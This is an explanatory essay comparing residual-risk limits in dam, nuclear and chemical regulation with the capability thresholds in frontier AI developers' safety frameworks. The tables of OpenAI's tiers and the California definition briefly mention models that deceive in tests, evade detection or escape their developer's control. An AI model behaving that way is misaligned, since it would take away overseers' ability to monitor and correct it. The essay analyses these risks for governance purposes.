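# Who accepts residual risk when frontier AI safety thresholds are set

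## Residual risk and the people it involves

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Dams, reactors and chemical plants all carry some, and the people who live with it are often not the people who gain most from the activity or who decided that it should go ahead. For example, California's Department of Water Resources owns and runs Oroville Dam, on the Feather River in the north of the state. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the dam is the central part of a project that sends water hundreds of miles south, and that the project's biggest customer is the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California. If the dam failed, the district's customers would lose some of their water, while people along the Feather River could lose their homes or their lives.

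In February 2017 both of Oroville Dam's spillways eroded badly while releasing floodwater. Fears for the structures at the top of the spillways led to the evacuation of 188,000 people downstream, according to the California Department of Water Resources' *Oroville Dam Safety Comprehensive Needs Assessment Summary* (2020). The dam held, and the department then spent almost three years studying the whole site. It led the study itself as the dam's owner, according to *Oroville Dam Safety Comprehensive Needs Assessment*. Independent dam experts reviewed the work, and a community group chosen by two state legislators met regularly with the department. In *DWR Releases Oroville Dam Comprehensive Needs Assessment Summary Report*, the department announced that the dam was safe to operate and needed no urgent repairs, and listed further projects to reduce the risk.

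*Comprehensive Needs Assessment Oroville Dam and Appurtenant Facilities* describes alternative plans, with different levels of investment and residual risk, which the study teams gave the department to consider. Because the engineers did not settle on one right level of safety, the owner had the choice, at least in the first instance, of how much danger to leave downstream. Some of the people exposed to that danger also benefit from the dam. The department credits its facilities with flood control as well as water supply, and a dam that holds back winter floods protects some of the towns that its failure would destroy.

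### Risk, tolerable and acceptable

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as the water behind a dam or the fuel in a reactor. "Risk" is a looser word. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson lists five meanings, including an unwanted event, the cause of that event (roughly, the hazard), its probability, and the harm to expect from it on average. Safety regulators usually mean the likelihood and severity of harm taken together, as do Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

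Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills a particular person, or a defined hypothetical one. Societal risk is the chance of events that harm many people at once, and analysts often state it as how often N or more people would die. A hazard can pose a low individual risk but a serious societal risk. Suppose 2,000 people live below a dam that has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year, and a failure would kill them all. Each resident's individual risk is then one in a million a year, about ten times the risk of death by lightning in Britain, and the average toll is 0.002 deaths a year. But a failure would kill all 2,000 people at once, whereas lightning generally kills one person at a time. A disaster on this scale happened in 1963, when water overtopped a dam in northern Italy and killed more than 2,000 people.

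The lightning and dam figures come from *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's industrial safety regulator, wrote for the general public after an inquiry into a planned reactor and revised in 1992. Its most influential passage distinguishes "acceptable" from "tolerable", which people often use interchangeably. A risk is acceptable if people are prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of certain benefits and trust that someone is controlling it properly, while keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible. Regulators call a risk broadly acceptable when it is so low that they usually ask for no further reduction. By this usage, the risk at Oroville looks tolerable rather than acceptable, because the dam may operate while work to make it safer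 continues.

The definition refers to what "we" are willing to live with, as if the same people both ran the risk and enjoyed the benefit. The Executive knew that this was often untrue. A few paragraphs later, it gives the example of a dam, which puts people nearby at risk while people further away share the benefits.

### The three-party model

In 2007 Hansson and a colleague, the philosopher Hélène Hermansson, proposed a model that breaks up this "we". It has three roles. The exposed party may suffer the harm, the beneficiary gains from the activity, and the decision-maker determines whether and how it goes ahead. One person can hold several roles: a rock climber on a free weekend holds all three. The model takes the roles in pairs and poses seven questions about how they relate. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*,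 set them out in full; in paraphrase they are:

1. How much do the people at risk gain from being at risk?
2. Is the split of risks and benefits fair?
3. If it is unfair, could compensation or a different split make it less so?
4. How much say do the people at risk have over their exposure?
5. Can they get all the information that matters to them?
6. Does the risk fall on anyone whom it is impossible to inform or include?
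7. Does the decision-maker profit from the exposure of others?

All of these questions can be answered without a probability. That helps where nobody can estimate probabilities well, but it also means the questions cannot replace a calculation of how likely the dam is to fail. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018), which describes a later version of the method, presents it as a supplement to ordinary risk analysis. The questions also do not produce a verdict. What counts as a fair split in question 2 depends on the analyst's moral theory.

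The later version adds a step in which the analyst looks for troubling combinations of roles. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) applies it to rollups, services that process transactions on behalf of the Ethereum blockchain, and reports two such combinations. In one, a party makes decisions and benefits from them without bearing a matching share of the risk, which encourages it to take risks that fall on others and makes it hard to hold to account. In the other, people are exposed to risk without benefiting or having a say.

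A common but less obvious position between these is that of people who are exposed to the risk and benefit but do not decide. Ishmaev and colleagues allow that such people may end up much better off, but still find the procedure deficient because someone else made the choice. The size of the benefit also matters. In their view, a rollup user who saves a little on one transaction but runs a small chance of losing everything deposited is closer to being merely exposed. Much also depends on whether people can leave. In 86 percent of the 129 projects they examined, the operators could change the underlying contracts immediately, which left users no time to withdraw their money first.

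### The roles at a nuclear plant

For a nuclear plant, the roles fall out roughly as follows.

| Party | Exposed | Benefits | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating company | Mainly through its finances | Yes, through revenue | Yes, within its licence |
| Safety regulator | No more than the public | Not from the plant's profits | Yes, on the licence |
| Workers | Yes | Yes, through wages | Little |
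| Neighbours | Yes | Usually, through electricity | Little |
| Distant customers | Much less | Yes, through electricity | Little |
| Future generations | Yes, through waste | Uncertain | No |

Neighbours and distant customers may get the same electricity at the same price, so the neighbours get nothing in return for their extra exposure unless someone compensates them. Future generations are the standard answer to question 6. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand also point out that the operating company takes the largest share of the gains, at least in money, while a major accident can cost more than the company and its insurers can pay. After the Fukushima accident, the Japanese government helped pay the bill. Taxpayers are therefore exposed too, including those who live far from any reactor.

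The regulator's row matters most for the comparison with AI. The Health and Safety Executive, then the licensing authority for British reactors, described itself as normally able to decide without interference from government departments or the nuclear industry. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) uses the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's term "adjudicatory" for this relationship, in which one party decides, a second gains and a third bears the risk. Wolff calls it an externality when the party that decides also gains and another bears the risk.

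A list of roles does not show how independent the adjudicator is. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand criticise the three-party model for this, because it treats people as individuals with roles and neglects the institutions around them. In France the state owns the national electricity company, which runs nuclear plants, whereas in the United States many different companies run them. The French state therefore has a financial interest in the plants that its own energy policy favours, and the three roles alone would not show this.

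### The roles for a frontier AI model

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. The risks at issue are severe, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or a system that escapes human control. Koessler and colleagues illustrate residual risk with a company that, by releasing a model, might accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone malicious uses it to obtain a biological weapon. The victims of such a weapon may include people who have never heard of the model.

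Developers set out how they handle these risks in a frontier safety framework, a published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. The policy links test results to safeguards and to decisions about whether to continue developing or release a model.

A capability threshold is a specified ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a decision on whether to proceed. An example is the ability to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. Developers can test for an ability more easily than they can estimate a risk, but the ability is only a stand-in for the harm that might follow.

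A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They suggest using risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds.

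At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". The phrase resembles the language of nuclear regulation, but it doesn't specify who decides which risks are intolerable. For now, the roles appear to be as follows.

| Party | Exposed | Benefits | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, its people as much as anyone | Yes, through revenue and influence | Yes |
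| Governments | Through the public they answer for | Through economic and other gains | Where the law gives them power |
| Users | Yes | Yes | Only over their own use |
| Non-users | Yes | Indirectly, or not at all | No, except as citizens |
| Future people | Yes | Uncertain | No |

The developer only partly fits the first troubling combination, in which a party decides and benefits without being exposed to the risk. It decides and benefits, but its staff would also be at risk from an engineered pandemic that its model helped to make. This gives them a reason for care that the customers of a distant dam do not have. Still, they face about the same risk as everyone else and gain far more.

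Governments share the decision to some degree. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places stricter requirements on providers of general-purpose models classed as posing systemic risk. Setting these requirements is not the same as having an adjudicator approve each model's remaining risk.

Users are the difficult case because they are exposed to the risk but also benefit, often a good deal. Douglas and colleagues discuss a simpler case, the self-driving taxi. The passenger chose the ride, benefits from it, and can hold the company to account. Other road users did not choose it, and their only way to keep the taxis off their streets is to campaign for a ban. The company has limited power over the passenger, but Douglas and colleagues call its relationship with other road users one of domination, because little beyond traffic law restrains what it may expose them to.

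Someone who uses a frontier model is in the passenger's position for some harms and in the pedestrian's for others. If the model gives bad medical advice, the harm falls on the person who asked, and that person could have asked elsewhere or not at all. If the model helps someone else attack a power grid, people lose power whether or not they had an account. Cancelling a subscription ends the benefit but does not change this second kind of exposure. Users do benefit, but not in exchange for that exposure, and using the model is weak evidence that they have agreed to the risk.

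Non-users may also benefit indirectly, for example from a medicine that AI helped to find, much as towns on the Feather River benefit from flood control. People not yet born may inherit such benefits along with the dangers. Whether a group is exposed to the risk without benefiting depends on how large these indirect benefits are and whether they reach that group, which has to be shown in each case. Where the benefits don't reach them, non-users and future people are in the second troubling combination, and future people also cannot be told about the risk.

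### Grounds and authority

The Health and Safety Executive wrote that final judgements on whether a risk is tolerable are not for experts alone but "for the people who have to bear the risks". It also wrote that once society regulates a risk, the individuals who bear that risk no longer make the judgement themselves. Both statements are right, and in the Executive's view, public discussion, representative institutions and the law can reconcile them. Koessler and colleagues take a similar view of AI. They call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, but also encourage companies to start experimenting with their own.

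Leaving the remaining risk with people who did not choose it requires both grounds and authority. The grounds might include an upper limit on imposed risk, a test for when further reduction may stop, a benefit large enough to justify the risk that is left, or compensation for those who bear it. Authority requires a decision-maker with a right to decide for others, and some substitute for individual consent, which nobody can collect from millions of people.

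## The limit regulators set on risk imposed on the public

An upper limit on imposed risk gives each exposed person some protection that does not depend on how much other people gain. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set such a limit for nuclear power in 1988, as part of a framework that sorts risks into three regions. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE extended the framework to all the hazards it regulates and explained its reasoning. The numerical limits are guidelines, not law, and HSE warned against treating them as rigid.

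### The three regions

Regulators rule out an activity whose risk falls in the unacceptable region, whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. The Health and Safety Executive wrote in 1992 that employers must meet certain basic standards even if doing so puts them out of business. Outright bans are rare, though. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine in 1967 because this potent carcinogen passes easily into the air, which makes workers' exposure very hard to control. There are also short-lived exceptions, as when a rescue crew runs an otherwise intolerable risk to save lives.

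An activity in the tolerable region may go ahead, but the operator must assess the risk properly, review it from time to time and keep it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions applies even in the broadly acceptable region.

HSE explained this structure in 2001 as a combination of three criteria that regulators use:

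- An equity criterion gives everyone an unconditional right to a certain level of protection.
- A utility criterion weighs the cost of a safety measure against the harm it would prevent.
- A technology criterion calls for state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances.

HSE found problems with using equity, utility or technology as the only criterion. Regulators who rely on equity alone may plan for unrealistic worst cases at disproportionate cost. Utility sets no upper limit on the risk one person may have to bear. Technology ignores cost, and would require furniture makers to work in conditions as clean as those in a medicines factory. The combined framework uses equity in the unacceptable region and mainly utility in the tolerable and broadly acceptable regions, with technology in a supporting role in all three.

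Below the limit, regulators weigh the risk to people who gain nothing from an activity together with other people's costs and benefits. Above it, benefits to others should not count, although the allowance for "exceptional reasons" means this protection is not fully unconditional.

### Where the yearly limits come from

| Yearly risk of death | What it marks | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Limit for workers | The most that large groups of workers ordinarily accept |
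| 1 in 10,000 | Limit for any member of the public | A tenth of the workers' limit; about the risk of dying in traffic |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear power stations | The figure proposed in the Barnes report |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Top of the broadly acceptable region | About the risk of electrocution at home |

The Health and Safety Executive based the limit for workers on accident statistics. In 1992 it found that hardly any large group of workers in Britain faced a risk much above 1 in 1,000 a year. The exceptions were fishermen and some small groups, such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers. The Executive therefore took 1 in 1,000 a year as the highest risk that any substantial group of workers should bear for a large part of their working lives.

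The public's limit is lower for two reasons. Workers know the risks of their job and have some choice about taking them, whereas neighbours cannot choose whether to be exposed. The public also includes people who are especially vulnerable to harm. The Executive concluded that the public's limit should be at least ten times lower than the workers' limit, or 1 in 10,000, but it gave no calculation for the factor of ten.

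It then remarked that 1 in 10,000 "as it happens" matched the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident. The road figure is therefore a check on the limit rather than its source. Someone exposed to the maximum risk allowed would face about as much risk from the plant as from traffic, in addition to the traffic risk. The limit applies to each plant separately, so a person living near three plants could in principle bear three times the limit.

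The benchmark for new nuclear stations came instead from the public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset. Michael Barnes, the barrister who held the inquiry, proposed in his 1990 report a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for any member of the public. The Executive read this as a condition for accepting that station. It kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large industrial plants in general and adopted 1 in 100,000 as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, because it judged that a new station could broadly achieve it. The benchmark therefore reflects what was technically achievable at least as much as the risk neighbours should have to accept. The Executive expected most people near such a station to face a risk of about 1 in a million, and "a handful" to be slightly above the benchmark.

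Barnes also suggested an average limit of 1 in 5,000 for workers at the plant. The Executive declined to make this a regulatory standard because an average depends on who is counted. A company could lower the average without making anyone safer by including staff who never go near the radiation.

The broadly acceptable level is a risk of death of 1 in a million a year. HSE thought that people do not change their behaviour in response to risks at or below this level, provided they get some benefit and someone is taking proper precautions. HSE later compared the level with the risk of dying from any cause, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. An extra risk of 1 in a million raises that by one part in 10,000.

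### When the average hides a household

Suppose 10,000 people live near a chemical works. A family of four lives beside the fence, and each of them has a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of dying in an accident there. For everyone else the chance is 1 in 2 million. The average across all 10,000 people is about 0.6 in a million, which would be broadly acceptable if it were the only figure. But each member of the family faces a risk twice the limit for the public.

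A regulator who considered only costs and expected deaths might take no action, since the works would kill a member of this family about once in 1,250 years on average. Under the equity criterion, the operator must at least halve each member's annual risk, perhaps by moving a storage tank away from the fence, or stop operating. This requirement applies however much the works benefits the other 9,996 people. Once each member's annual risk is below 1 in 10,000, it is tolerable, but the operator must still reduce it as far as the cost test requires.

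Regulators usually calculate the risk to a hypothetical person, such as someone who lives at the most exposed spot and follows a fixed pattern of life, rather than to a real family. An operator therefore cannot argue that the risk is lower because the neighbours happen to be out all day. HSE gave a harsher example from the workplace, in which an employer limits each worker's exposure by regularly dismissing staff and hiring replacements.

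Averages can also mislead about the risk to workers on a site. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) describes an accident that would kill six operators and four maintenance technicians. Each technician is at greater risk, even though more operators would die, because 30 operators share the shifts, compared with eight technicians. If the accident happens, an operator has a one in five chance of being killed and a technician has a one in two chance.

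In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from domestic gas, averaged over the population of Great Britain, was 1 in 1,510,000, which is below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were avoiding the cost of simple safety checks and leaving their tenants, often young people, at greater risk.

### Accidents that kill many people

In 2001, HSE proposed a separate limit for societal risk. It would treat the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency was more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

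The criterion goes back to Canvey Island on the Thames, where people live close to large petrochemical installations. The Health and Safety Executive studied the chance of a major accident there, and the studies led to safety improvements. It estimated that the improvements had cut the chance of an accident killing or seriously injuring more than 1,500 people to about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The societal limit is therefore a precedent, generalised from the risk ministers accepted on behalf of one community at an existing site.

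The number of deaths attached to the precedent has changed. In 1991, a government advisory committee studying the transport of dangerous substances used Canvey to set a limit of 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year. The 2001 criterion kept the frequency but lowered the number of deaths to 50, making it about ten times stricter. HSE also attributed this figure to Canvey, and did not explain the change when it set out the criterion. It warned that the criterion might not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam, so the criterion would not settle what risk is tolerable below Oroville.

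A single point gives little information about accidents of other sizes, so analysts use a frequency-number curve for these. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows the yearly chance of an accident that kills N or more people. Stanley and colleagues explain that HSE's 2012 guidance for chemical sites extends the 50-death point into a line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. A second line, 100 times lower, marks the top of the broadly acceptable region.

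| Deaths in one accident | Intolerable if more frequent than | Broadly acceptable if less frequent than |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 500,000 a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10,000,000 a year |

A curve has to be compared with these lines at every value of N, because a site can be under the upper line at one value and over it at another. Suppose a site has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of a fire that kills 10 people, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a gas release that kills 200. The chance of 10 or more deaths is the sum of the two, about 1 in 1,700, which is under the upper line. The chance of 50 or more deaths is 1 in 10,000, because only the gas release is that large, and this is also under the line. But at 200 deaths the line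 is at 1 in 20,000, and the site's chance is still 1 in 10,000, twice as high.

The upper line is less strict than the word "intolerable" suggests. The 2012 guidance instead calls risks above it "uncomfortably high". Stanley and colleagues, who are safety consultants, think this is probably because HSE's policy is not to force sites to reduce societal risk on this ground. They find, however, that industry treats the two terms as equivalent.

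Setting a limit on the combined risk from many plants has proved even harder. In 1988 the Health and Safety Executive proposed limiting the risk from a whole programme of modern reactors to one considerable accident in 10,000 years. By 1992 it had decided to apply a limit to each plant instead, because nobody knew how risky future designs would be and the government would have to decide on new stations one at a time. It still thought there was clearly a maximum number of reactors the country could tolerate, but could not say what it was. Plants that each meet the limit can therefore add up to a total risk that nobody has judged tolerable.

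### American and Dutch limits

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals for reactors in 1986. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, and the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. These goals come to roughly 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year, both far below the British limit. They guide the Commission's rule-making but are not limits that each plant must meet. Because they are set for the average neighbour, they would not necessarily protect the people living closest to a plant.

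Dutch planning law protects a family living near a hazardous plant by limiting the risk at each location. It measures that risk as the yearly chance that a person who stayed there all year, without protection, would die in an accident at the plant. Homes are not allowed where this chance is above 1 in a million. Dutch policymakers based the limit on the death rate of children aged 10 to 14, the age group with the lowest rate, which was about 1 in 10,000 a year. They decided that a plant should add no more than 1% to it.

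The Dutch limit is 100 times stricter than Britain's limit for the public, although British planning advice narrows the gap. HSE advises against most new housing where a hypothetical resident's risk would exceed 10 in a million a year, and does not object where it would be under 1 in a million. It is stricter about new homes because refusing planning permission costs little compared with altering an existing development. A family may therefore continue to live with a risk that would prevent a new house from being built next door. Cost has some influence on where Britain sets its thresholds, even though the equity criterion is supposed to exclude it.

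The Dutch have also treated large accidents more severely than the British, whose line gives no extra weight to disasters. The traditional Dutch guide value for societal risk has a slope of −2, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times rarer.

### Objections to the limits

HSE conceded that its limits for individuals "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 12,984 for workers in agriculture, forestry and related industries, and 1 in 21,438 in construction, both far below the workers' limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE explained that it had derived the limits from the activities hardest to control. It added that a hazard severe enough to reach the limits usually causes public concern, which often plays a far greater role in the decision.

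This shows that the limits contribute little to British safety, which comes mostly from good practice, the duty to keep reducing risk, and stricter figures such as the nuclear benchmark. But industry-wide averages cannot show that nobody is over the limit, for the same reason that the average around the chemical works could not. A limit on individual risk is meant to protect the few people whom a cost test would leave unprotected, and it can be worth having even if it seldom applies.

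A more serious complaint is that the limits rest on comparisons with risks that people chose. The workers' limit comes from jobs that people took, often because they had no better option, and the public's limit is a fraction of it. If any chosen risk could serve as a standard, the limit could be 1 in 100 a year, the Health and Safety Executive's figure for five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend. The Executive accepted much of this complaint. It wrote that people want risks imposed by others to be much lower than those they accept for themselves, and it set the public's limit below the workers' for that reason.

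The reply justifies a lower limit for the public, but not this specific limit. A factor of 100 would fit the same reasoning, and the Dutch started from a death rate that no one chose and arrived at a figure 100 times lower. The comparisons help people grasp how large a risk is, but they cannot determine how much of it one person may impose on another, which is a political judgement.

Applying the limits also requires an estimate of the risk. For nuclear accidents, the estimates are based on failure rates for pumps, valves and other parts, which analysts combine into chains of events. The Executive acknowledged gaps in these estimates and said that a calculated chance of 1 in a million should not be taken literally. Such a figure meant only that the event was far less likely than a familiar danger such as a fatal car accident. The Executive judged that human error and similar factors would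 raise the chance of a large release by less than a factor of ten. For software in safety systems, it would not accept a claimed failure rate below one in 10,000 demands, and it insisted that operators back up such software with simpler equipment.

HSE's broader answer is that the framework can work without a number. Operators must follow recognised good practice whatever the risk estimate, and regulators can ban an activity because nobody can be confident of controlling it, as they did with 2-naphthylamine. This is a good defence of the three regions, but not of the numerical limits where estimates are poor. Stanley and colleagues find that even in the chemical industry, which has a long record of accidents and failures to draw on, similar plants use risk targets that are sometimes orders of magnitude apart. Regulators of a technology without such a record could still use the idea of an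 unacceptable region, but they would need another way to decide which activities fall into it.

### The British figures in 2026

The limits still stand, but the government wants the nuclear industry to apply them less cautiously. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), which the government commissioned, concluded that regulators often make decisions out of proportion to the risk, and that the government, not individual regulators, should define the national standard for tolerable risk.

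The UK government's response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), left the framework and the legal limits on radiation doses unchanged but objected to how the sector interprets the framework. Its main example was a target in the guidance of the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now licenses British reactors. The target is a dose to the public of 0.02 millisieverts from a nuclear site. The government called this overly conservative because the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources.

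The Health and Safety Executive estimated in 1992 that each millisievert carries a 5 in 100,000 risk of fatal cancer, so a yearly dose of 0.02 millisieverts corresponds to a risk of 1 in a million. The dispute is therefore about the bottom of the tolerable region. Under the framework, regulators usually stop asking operators to reduce risk further at 1 in a million, but the government believes that operators must now spend heavily to reach that level. That is a reasonable complaint if the spending doesn't improve health. The comparison with 2.6 millisieverts supports it less well, since most of that dose comes from nature and medicine, and nobody imposes it on a plant's neighbours to generate electricity for other people.

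The UK government promised that an expert panel would define the framework's terms for the nuclear sector by June 2026. At the end of September, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported a finding by the Centre for British Progress that clarifications of "risk definitions" were more than 90 days late. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has also been revising the principles its inspectors use to judge safety. It consulted the public until 18 September and expected to publish the final version in December (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future UK nuclear*, 2026). The regulators will decide how far to adopt the panel's advice in their guidance, but the government has said that it will take further action if the result is not what it intended.

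## What frontier safety frameworks use as a limit

AI developers mostly decide which models need stronger safeguards by looking at what the models can do, rather than by estimating how many people the models might kill. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, says that developers' capability thresholds are meant to keep severe risks "within acceptable levels". That phrase doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so the answer has to come from the procedure developers follow.

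### From threat model to decision

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers the whole procedure. OpenAI wrote it to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. For the danger that a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, the steps are roughly these:

1. Experts inside and outside the company work out how the model could contribute to the harm. This is the threat model. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), for example, an attacker has to plan the attack, obtain a design such as a DNA sequence, build the agent and test it. The developer looks for the stages at which its model could get an attacker past an obstacle.
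2. The developer describes an ability that would remove such an obstacle. OpenAI's description is "meaningful" help that enables people with a basic technical background to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021.
3. Staff test the model for the ability. They start with tests that are easy to repeat and for which they have set a trigger score in advance. A low score can help rule the ability out. A high score does not prove that the model has it, so they also consult experts, commission outside evaluations and then make a "holistic judgment".
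4. If the model has the ability, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers.
5. The developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is, OpenAI may release the model, and it records its reasons along with foreseeable changes that would undermine them. If not, it adds safeguards or withholds the model.

OpenAI builds some caution into its testing by treating a test result as a lower bound on what users may get out of the model, because better tools and techniques may appear later. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

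The tolerance for harm is easiest to see in the final judgement, because the framework doesn't define "acceptable". But earlier choices also tolerate some harm. Setting the threshold at "meaningful" help excludes lesser help. A higher trigger score lets more borderline models through without further study. And since no safeguard stops everyone, somebody has to decide how many failures to accept.

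Suppose that ten people a year would try to use a model to make a weapon that could kill more than 50 people. If the safeguards stop 95% of them and 1% of the rest succeed, the chance of an attack is about 1 in 200 a year. A developer that releases the model accepts that risk, even if no one has calculated it. To reduce the risk to 1 in 5,000 a year, the safeguards would have to stop 99.8% of attempts. These figures are invented, but every release of a dangerous model means accepting some probability of an attack.

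### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI sorts abilities into three tiers for each type of risk. In shortened form, they are:

| Tier | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help no better than public sources, or technical help with known methods | Little more than a search engine offers, or minor help to experts | Handles multi-step tasks below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
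| 2 | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole attacks on fairly well-defended targets | Enables novices to create known threats | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks; can reliably evade many methods of detection |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a threat by itself when connected to equipment | Outdoes the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |

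A fourth type, harmful manipulation, has no tiers yet. OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand.

OpenAI's "risk tiers" rank models by ability, so a Tier 3 model that only a few vetted researchers can use may pose less risk than a Tier 2 model that anyone can use with weak safeguards. OpenAI reviews the tiers when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. It does not name a tier at which it rules out release, or state how much risk may remain at any tier.

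Tier 1, the lowest tier, also involves accepting some risk, because it includes models that make weapons work somewhat easier for experts. That may well be reasonable, since experts are few and could manage without the model. But this is a judgement about how many experts there are and what they want, which testing the model cannot settle.

Koessler and colleagues similarly argued in 2024 that risk also depends on how many malicious people there are, how capable they are and how well society has prepared, none of which is reflected in a model's abilities. They found that companies seemed to consider mostly whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. This can make a threshold too strict or too lax. OpenAI now reports that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for every type of risk except manipulation, but its framework includes no risk level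 to compare those estimates with.

### Fifty deaths, but how often?

OpenAI's definition of systemic risk comes closest to a numerical limit. It includes risks that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. California's definition of catastrophic risk, which xAI quotes, uses the same figures, but it counts serious injuries together with deaths and covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user.

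Neither definition specifies a frequency. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", which presumably excludes far-fetched risks, but neither definition sets a numerical threshold for when a risk becomes material or too large to accept.

British regulation also uses the figure of 50 deaths, but pairs it with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year at a major industrial site. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, advised inspectors of major chemical sites that this was the only criterion for societal risk that Britain had adopted. The frequency lets a regulator distinguish a plant with a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 50 people from one with a 1 in 100,000 chance. Both could count as catastrophic risks under a definition like California's, which uses 50 deaths to decide which risks a developer has to manage. The British criterion helps decide how much of the risk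 may remain. HSE did not enforce on the basis of this criterion alone, but an inspector could still tell whether a site met it.

A frequency for AI would need more than a number. Koessler and colleagues list several matters that whoever sets it would have to settle:

- Over what period does the harm count? Twelve months would suit a company's planning, but someone might take several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help.
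- Where does it count? American nuclear regulators consider individuals within one mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles. A model can contribute to harm anywhere in the world.
- How many dangers does one limit cover? American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers, namely debris, toxic gas and blast. They later set one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. A developer with separate limits for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control would likewise have to consider what they add up to.

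Britain applies its criterion to one site. For AI, the unit could be a model, a developer or the whole industry, and a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year would mean something very different for each.

### How other developers word "low enough"

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) follow much the same procedure as OpenAI's, but differ in how they describe a low enough risk.

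| Developer | Wording | What goes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April | "an acceptable level" | Met automatically if the model has reached none of the listed abilities |
| Meta, April | "moderate or lower" | The model could not "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe scenario |
| xAI, June | "acceptable" | Includes "a margin of security" |
| Microsoft, February | "low or medium" | Benefits must also "outweigh any residual risk" |

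Microsoft's wording is the most informative because it describes what counts as medium risk. On its scale for weapons, a medium-risk model gives some help to someone with PhD-level training who wants to develop a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Microsoft allows the release of such a model with its ordinary safeguards. This states a tolerance in words that an outsider can disagree with. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible while the science is still developing. For loss of control and manipulation, it is still researching what its acceptance criteria should be.

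Meta's scale depends on the word "substantially" and on which catastrophes Meta includes. One of its four tests for inclusion is that the outcome must be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill without general-purpose AI. Meta handles harms that fail this test through its other safety processes.

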